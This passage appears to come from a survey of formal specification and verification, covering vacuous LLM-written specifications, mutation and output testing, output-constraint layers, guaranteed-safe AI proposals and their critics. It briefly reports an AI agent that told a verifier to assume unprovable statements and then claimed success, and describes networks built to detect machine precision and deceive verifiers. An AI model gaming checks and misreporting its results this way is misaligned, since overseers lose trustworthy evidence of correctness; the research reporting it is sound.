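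*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that write specifications for existing Java code and found this fault on a large scale. Houdini, an older tool, starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so it never disproves one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rates in the study, 94.2% and 66.9% on two collections of programs. But in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. Testing the preconditions on a few ordinary inputs would have exposed this.

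### Does it exclude anything?

A requirement is vacuous if it is satisfied without restricting the behaviour it was written to restrict. This can happen because its precondition is contradictory or because its postcondition is always true, as in "the result contains zero or more numbers". To test for this, a developer can use a logic solver to search for a valid input and an output that together break the requirement. If there are none, the requirement is vacuous.

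The faulty sorting specification passes this test because, for the input [3, 1, 3], it excludes the out-of-order output [3, 1]. A more demanding test is to look for a program that meets the specification without doing the task. A program that returns an empty list, zero or the input unchanged takes a minute to try. Here, the program that returns an empty list meets the specification, which reveals the fault.

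In Misu and colleagues' study, 22.7% of the 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted had no postcondition. More than half of those were completely empty, because the model had returned the original program without annotations.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue that a single "verified" rate hides three separate questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. To separate the first two, they reproduced a 2025 method by Li and colleagues in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions to each problem in three collections. An automatic check then tested whether each accepted program had a postcondition and whether it mentioned any condition or function defined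 in the separate specification.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, the verifier had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish running, so "99.1% verified" does not mean "99.1% proved correct". The model was following Li and colleagues' prompt, whose worked example has no postcondition either. Most of the programs were also right, as 92.6% of all the HumanEval solutions passed the basic tests.

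Vempaty and colleagues warn that their check tests only the form of a postcondition, not whether it is vacuous. It would reject a complete sorting condition written directly into the program but accept a reference to a condition named "SortedAndDistinct" that someone had defined as always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful specifications. The share of programs with any postcondition is easier to interpret, because a program without one has no stated result to prove.

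### Trying right and wrong outputs

Known outputs test a specification more directly. It should permit the right ones and exclude the wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 3], three versions of the sorting specification give these results:

| Output | Fault | Corrected version | Faulty version | "In ascending order" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| [3, 1] | Wrong order | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
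| [1, 3, 3] | Duplicate kept | Excluded | Excluded | Permitted |
| [1, 2, 3] | Number invented | Excluded | Excluded | Permitted |
| [1] | Number lost | Excluded | Permitted | Permitted |
| [] | Everything lost | Excluded | Permitted | Permitted |

Testing a requirement on correct outputs can show that it is too strict, but all of these versions pass that test. To find out that a requirement is too weak, a tester has to try a wrong output that it accepts. The faulty version rejects the first three wrong outputs, so a tester who tried only those would have given it a perfect score.

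Misu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the specifications the verifier had accepted. They took correct outputs from a trusted version of each program and altered them to make wrong ones, for instance by adding 1 to a number. Only 35.6% of the specifications permitted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and excluded at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Many were too weak, including 18.9% that permitted every correct output but excluded fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

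When a test relies on proof, a failed proof may mean that the specification excludes the output or that the prover isn't good enough. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, which tested specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems on an average of 756 right outputs and 10 wrong ones per problem. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 28.05% of the problems. But when the researchers tested their own hand-written and reviewed specifications on the right outputs alone, the same model could complete the proofs for only 30.49%. The low score therefore reflects weak proving at least as much as weak specifications.

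In this study, every specification that passed the test on right outputs also passed the test on wrong outputs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a specification that accepts many right outputs is usually precise. But the test on wrong outputs was lenient, because a specification failed only if the model could prove that it permitted a wrong output. Of the specifications that passed every test, 31.0% could be proved equivalent to the hand-written version. The rest may differ from it, or they may be equivalent but hard to prove so.

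A sound specification can also fail to verify. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had language models complete the specifications of 303 C functions. The models preserved the intended preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed the verifier, mostly because the models made mistakes with the verifier's notation and memory rules.

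Tests on known outputs also address Vempaty and colleagues' third question. Their system, VCG, releases a component as verified only if its proof refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one collection, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or translating the programs out of Dafny. But the specifications also looked weak even for programs that passed. Of the 1,316 programs in the second collection that passed, only 535 also passed a fuller set of checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

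### Altering the program

Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the specification is probably incomplete. With the faulty specification for the sorting program, the verifier would reject a version that sorts in descending order but accept one that drops the last number of the result.

Misu and colleagues show what the resulting scores mean, using a program that switches a letter's case and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote an inadequate specification for it that the verifier accepted. The specification required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition also ruled out valid characters such as "+". They then scored the specification by the share of 33 altered programs that failed verification, a measure taken from an earlier benchmark,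 FormalBench.

| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| Accepted but inadequate | 0.36 |
| The same, without the faulty precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

The score ranks the specifications correctly, but the empty one scores above 0 and the exact one scores below 1. The empty specification gets credit because the verifier cannot complete a routine safety check in some of the altered code. The exact specification does not exclude two altered programs because they behave just like the original, so no specification of behaviour could exclude them. A developer who saw a score of 0.36 would not know which part to fix, and repairing one of the two faults raised the score by only 0.03.

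Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions give better guidance. When Misu and colleagues showed the coding agent Codex these scores while it worked, the share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one collection and from 25% to 41% on the other. They measured this on tests the agent had not seen, so it could not simply fit its specifications to the test examples. Stronger specifications are harder to prove. Another agent, Claude Code, wrote more adequate postconditions with the scores, but its acceptance rate on the second collection fell from 68% to 45%.

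### Required behaviour that the specification leaves out

Altering a program only tests the behaviour that the specification describes. Suppose the request for a sorting program also says that the caller's original list must stay unchanged. A specification that describes the returned list exactly but doesn't mention the original would exclude every wrong result in the table and still permit a program that erases the original list.

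This was the most common fault found in *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which covers 500 reported issues in real Python projects. *SWE-PROOF* used the known fix for each issue to build reference specifications. The fixed code had to pass verification, while the original buggy code and most altered versions of the fix had to fail. Language models then tried to find flaws in each specification, for example by writing an incorrect program that met it.

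The researchers next asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications using only the issue and the project's code. On average, 56% passed an audit by language models. Only 3.9% failed because a buggy version of the described behaviour could satisfy them, while 42.5% left out part of what the issue required.

In a related test, the model wrote both a specification and a fix for each issue. The specification failed the audit for 92.3% of issues where the fix failed the project's hidden tests, and for 50.5% of issues where the fix passed. Bad specifications and bad fixes tend to occur together, although difficult issues could cause both. Working code is also poor evidence of a good specification, since about half of the successful fixes came with one that failed the audit. The auditors did not see the fixes or the test results, but Ma and colleagues describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence rather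 than proof.

The model resolved about 95% of the issues when given a correct reference specification, compared with 85.0% without help and 88.2% when told only where to make the change. Writing its own specification first made almost no difference.

### Checks from an independent source

A test is weaker if it comes from the same source as the specification, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 statements it generated about the code, yet the software contained serious errors.

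One error was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. A routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the method. The proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list, and the routine had none. It also passed the published tests for the smallest version. The error appeared only when Philipp tested the larger versions with known-answer tests, which pair official inputs with their exact outputs.

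Another error involved SSH, a protocol for secure connections. The agent put two values in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. Nobody had specified the order, so no proof covered it. When the software connected to OpenSSH, a program that other people had written, the connection appeared normal until the first encrypted message failed.

Human review caught a different problem, in which an agent told the verifier to assume statements it could not prove and then reported success. Philipp concludes that the main task left for people is to compare the specification with the published standard. The study does not measure how many faults such a review finds, and CLEVER's sorting specification shows that people can miss simple ones.

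A second person can make a review more systematic by writing another specification from the original request, without seeing the first. A solver can then search for an output that only one of the specifications permits. For the input [3, 1, 3], it could return the empty list, and the two authors would have to decide which specification is right. The comparison won't reveal a misreading that both authors share.

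### Requirements on a neural network's outputs

Most of these checks also work for requirements on neural outputs, and some are easier there. A solver can test the requirements for contradictions without using the network. It can also find redundant requirements by removing each one in turn and checking whether its removal allows any new outputs.

Testing a requirement against correct outputs is harder. A software team can often calculate the correct output for any input, but for a photograph it is usually available only as a label that someone has added. A label that conflicts with a requirement can disprove it, but the label may be wrong instead, as with ROAD-R's rule about moving towards and away, so someone has to look at the image.

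Labelled samples can put an upper bound on how often a requirement is false, though they cannot prove that it is always true. If a fraction p of cases break the requirement, the chance that n independent samples all obey it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 samples without an exception, a developer can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of similar cases. Here n counts only the samples that could have broken the requirement. For "anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist", n is the number of labelled things that are crossing.

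The samples also have to be independent, which successive frames of a video are not. If each of ROAD-R's 22 videos counts as one sample, a rule that holds in all of them could still fail in up to about 13% of similar videos.

Wrong outputs are easy to make, because a developer can change a true label without altering any program. However, the score must be interpreted differently, because a correct requirement can score low. For example, when a light is red, the traffic-light rule works as intended but catches only one of the three wrong answers, "red and green". Developers should therefore list the specific errors that each requirement is meant to prevent and check that it excludes them.

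Yang and colleagues note that their method needs only a description of the task and some right and wrong examples, not a reference program. A similar method could plausibly work for neural outputs, although they tested theirs only on software. A requirement that passes every test on human labels may still fail in use if the network's symbols have different meanings from those labels.

### A need that nobody stated

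Each of these checks compares a requirement with something else: the other requirements, a program, a set of examples or a reviewer's understanding. If a need is missing from all of them, none of these checks can reveal it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark, writing that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

Suppose the numbers in the sorting example are payments, and two customers have each paid £30. Someone who wants to remove payments entered twice by mistake asks for a sorted list without duplicates. The corrected specification is satisfiable, excludes all five wrong outputs in the table and matches the request word for word, but a program that meets it deletes one customer's payment.

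## What would have to be shown before a learned system is called provably safe?

Before calling a learned system provably safe, its developers would have to define safety in a form that software can check, model how the system's outputs affect the world, and prove that the system meets the definition within that model. They would also need evidence, which the proof cannot supply, that the definition captures what people need, that the model fits the world, and that the machine in use is the one the proof describes.

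### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's formula S, K ⊢ R, the world model supplies K, the safety specification states R, and the verifier checks that R follows from S and K.

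Besides a proof that nothing will ever go wrong, the framework accepts weaker evidence, either an upper limit on the probability of a violation or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification be a set of rules ranked by priority, and that the world model cover the car's other parts, the weather and people's behaviour. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

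Doubts about the world model weaken the guarantee by an amount developers can calculate. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is 96.5%, and if ε is one in 100,000, it is about 70%. The true figures may be higher, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. But someone has to estimate ε from observation, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that estimate.

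### Where an output-constraint layer fits

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens as a result. An output-constraint layer gives this limited kind of guarantee. Their framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The paper doesn't grade output-constraint layers, but its definitions suggest the following grades for one that enforces the traffic-light rule.

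| Component | Scale | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 0 | The only assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | 3 or 4 | The rule is hand-written and narrow (3), and it applies to real lights only through the network's learned meaning of "red" (4) |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 9 or 10 | A proof rules out any violation (9), and for simple layers a person can read and check it (10) |

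Level 5, the top grade for the world model, is for systems that need no model because their specification holds in every possible world. A supporter of these layers could claim the top grade here as well, since the layer's guarantee does hold in every world, but it does so only because the rule is about two labels and not about anything the car does.

A simple calculation shows what the layer contributes to safety. In the earlier example of a car that must never enter a junction on red, the car can do so only if the network misses the light, the software fails to order a stop for a light it has detected, or the car fails to stop when ordered. So, for each red light:

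P(car enters on red) ≤ P(light missed) + P(stop not ordered) + P(car fails to stop)

The layer reduces the middle term to zero, but if the network misses one red light in 1,000, the total is still at least one in 1,000.

### The case for proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of task. Testers find the weaknesses they think to look for, and a more capable adversary may find others. But no adversary, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) uses "provable" in a strong sense, meaning that the laws of physics rule out harm.

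Their plan depends on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this kind of software. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and release a virus, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would each require a proof of safety before acting. People would decide on the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the code and the proofs. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a small program can check a proof however it was found.

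Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in use would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, and developers would convert them into ordinary code. On this plan, "provably safe" would describe the program that replaced the learned system. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the learned system to remain, even if nobody understands it, as long as a verifier can check it or its outputs. Output-constraint layers take this second approach.

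Some proposed specifications are less complete than they look. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a computer that lets the thief in still meets the specification.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not realistic in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk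 of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

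A reader who commented on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal also includes narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet that goal by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anybody. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. It may well be possible to prove that the machine cannot make the listed pathogens. That wouldn't prove that it cannot make anything harmful, which is the claim Dickson disputes, because the list omits every pathogen that nobody has identified.

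Dickson also criticises the hope of guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. The criticism applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro than to the 2024 framework, which accepts limits on the probability of failure. To show the value of theory, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the forces involved. The example supports modelling, but it also supports Dickson's view of engineering, since the engineers achieved a low failure rate rather than a proof.

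Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, as in the calculation above. They add that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker has to predict the result of one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then examine the assumptions, though some may still be false.

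### Specifying and monitoring a learned component

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system's behaviour when a learned component's task is too hard to define. The guaranteed-safe proposal, which has 17 authors including Seshia, adopts this suggestion.

A world model can be too broad. If it allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier will report collisions that no car could avoid, and Seshia and colleagues warn that such false alarms can make verification useless. They suggest that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check while it runs.

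Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A car can use its wheel sensors to estimate whether the road has enough grip for it to stop in time. Checking that it has noticed every red light is harder, because a network that misses a light gives no sign of the error. A second sensor or a map of known traffic lights could help, but each relies on further assumptions.

### Does incompleteness rule out these guarantees?

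*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) claims that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases become complex enough. The paper's theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits, C(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output satisfies the policy". The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and any sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

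P(x) and C(x) > n

To see why, suppose it could. A program could search through all the system's proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement, and print the x it mentions. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n digits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n digits. But it prints x, so the complexity of x is less than n, which contradicts the statement.

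This argument would work just as well without P. It is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result that a formal system cannot prove that particular strings have a complexity above some threshold. The obstacle is proving that a case is complex, but a verifier only has to prove that the case complies.

Suppose a policy requires strings to end in 0. Half of all strings of any given length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of them are as complex as any string of that length. A verifier can certify each one by reading its last digit. Similarly, a street photograph may be extremely complex, but checking the traffic-light rule takes only two labels. For an output-constraint layer, a single proof covers every photograph.

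Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But the paper defines verification as the existence of a proof in a fixed formal system, so the recommendation could not be followed for a compliant case that had no such proof.

No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so any sound verifier for that property must fail on some programs. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing programs that are easy to verify and rejecting those they can't verify. They may reject some safe programs, but the ones they accept still have valid proofs.

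### From the proof to the running machine

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a robustness certificate. They searched efficiently for inputs that broke a verifier's certified claim about a trained network. They also constructed networks that caused a different type of verifier to give wrong results.

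A verifier that accounts for its own rounding can still be wrong about the network in use. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain that such a verifier correctly bounds what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but the real output depends on the machine's precision and the order of its operations. They built networks that detect the precision and order in use and change their behaviour in response. With the sum above, for example, a network could behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. Because these networks were built to deceive, the results don't show how often ordinary networks fail this way, and they matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the network's supplier.

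Rounding affects some output-constraint layers more than others. The hierarchical layer that raises parents' scores and the step that reorders class scores only compare and copy numbers, so rounding can't break the order they guarantee. A projection layer multiplies and divides, so rounding may put its output slightly beyond the limit. Designers can allow for this by tightening the limit by more than the largest possible rounding error, but they have to calculate that error for the machine in use.

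Software that processes the system's outputs can also undo the guarantee. Suppose a tracking program averages scores over two frames, and the threshold is 0.5. Red scores 1.0 and green 0.4 in the first frame, and red scores 0.4 and green 1.0 in the second. Each frame satisfies the traffic-light rule, but both averages are 0.7, so the tracker reports both red and green.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dickson adds that a customer who receives a valid proof still has to confirm that it describes the machine they bought. The customer cannot confirm this directly for a chatbot on a remote server.

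### Where the research stands in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to demonstrate AI working under mathematical safety guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. He has since moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

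His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and chose cybersecurity as the first application, with energy, transport and other physical systems to follow. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Dickson similarly predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Another critic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software made with AI but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

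Outside the programme, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, based on contributions from more than 20 leaders and specialists. The stated purpose of this verification is to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

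Software is a natural place to start because the property and the environment can be defined precisely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

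The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code).

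These limits make the claim easy to assess. The proof doesn't cover functions that none of the test programs call, or larger inputs. It also doesn't show that a library gives the right results. An image decoder could return a black picture for every file and still exit normally. But because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the common assumption that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

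### How safety engineers separate the questions

Safety engineers already distinguish a system that breaks from one that works as designed and still causes harm. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, because the specification is inadequate or a component performs too poorly in certain conditions. If low sun causes a classifier to label a red light green, nothing has broken and the output still satisfies the traffic-light rule, but the car may drive into the junction.

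ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can write requirements for the hazards they know about, but they need road tests, simulations and reports from vehicles in use to find the others. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In aviation, a group that included specialists from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration developed the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for approving aircraft systems. Applicants would have to show three things:

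- **Intent:** the behaviour they have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what they have defined, in the conditions they can foresee.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

An output-constraint layer mainly provides evidence of correctness, and how much it provides depends on how the developers define the intended behaviour. If they define it for a ROAD-R classifier as satisfying its 243 requirements, the layer comes close to establishing correctness. But people also want the labels to be true, so this definition does not capture their intent. The developers would also have to show that the network's choice among nearly five million admissible label sets is harmless, since nobody specified how it should choose. If they instead define the intended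 behaviour as labelling every object correctly, the definition is much closer to what people want, but the layer no longer proves that the classifier meets it.

### A form for the claim

A claim about a proved system can be checked more easily if it answers six questions: which property, of which outputs, for which inputs, on what assumptions, from whose requirements, and tested how. For a ROAD-R classifier with an output-constraint layer, the answers would be:

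| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which property? | The labels satisfy all 243 requirements. They may still be wrong. |
| Of which outputs? | The final set of labels for each box in each frame, at the chosen threshold. Objects that the network misses, changes between frames and the car's actions are not covered. |
| For which inputs? | Every image, including adversarial ones, and whatever the network has learned. |
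| On what assumptions? | The code follows the proved method, the hardware runs it faithfully, rounding doesn't affect compliance, and no later software changes the labels. |
| From whose requirements? | The ROAD-R researchers wrote them by hand and dropped any that conflicted with the human labels, including at least one sensible rule. They warn that the set may be incomplete. |
| Tested how? | The researchers compared the requirements with labels from 22 videos, some of which are faulty. In their tests, all 36 corrected versions had zero violations, and the best scored 31.81 out of 100 for accuracy. Those tests did not include driving a car. |

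To claim that the car never enters a junction on red, developers would have to change almost every answer. The property would concern the car's movement, and the inputs would be traffic situations. The assumptions would have to cover the road, the brakes and other drivers, and the tests would have to measure how often the network misses a red light.
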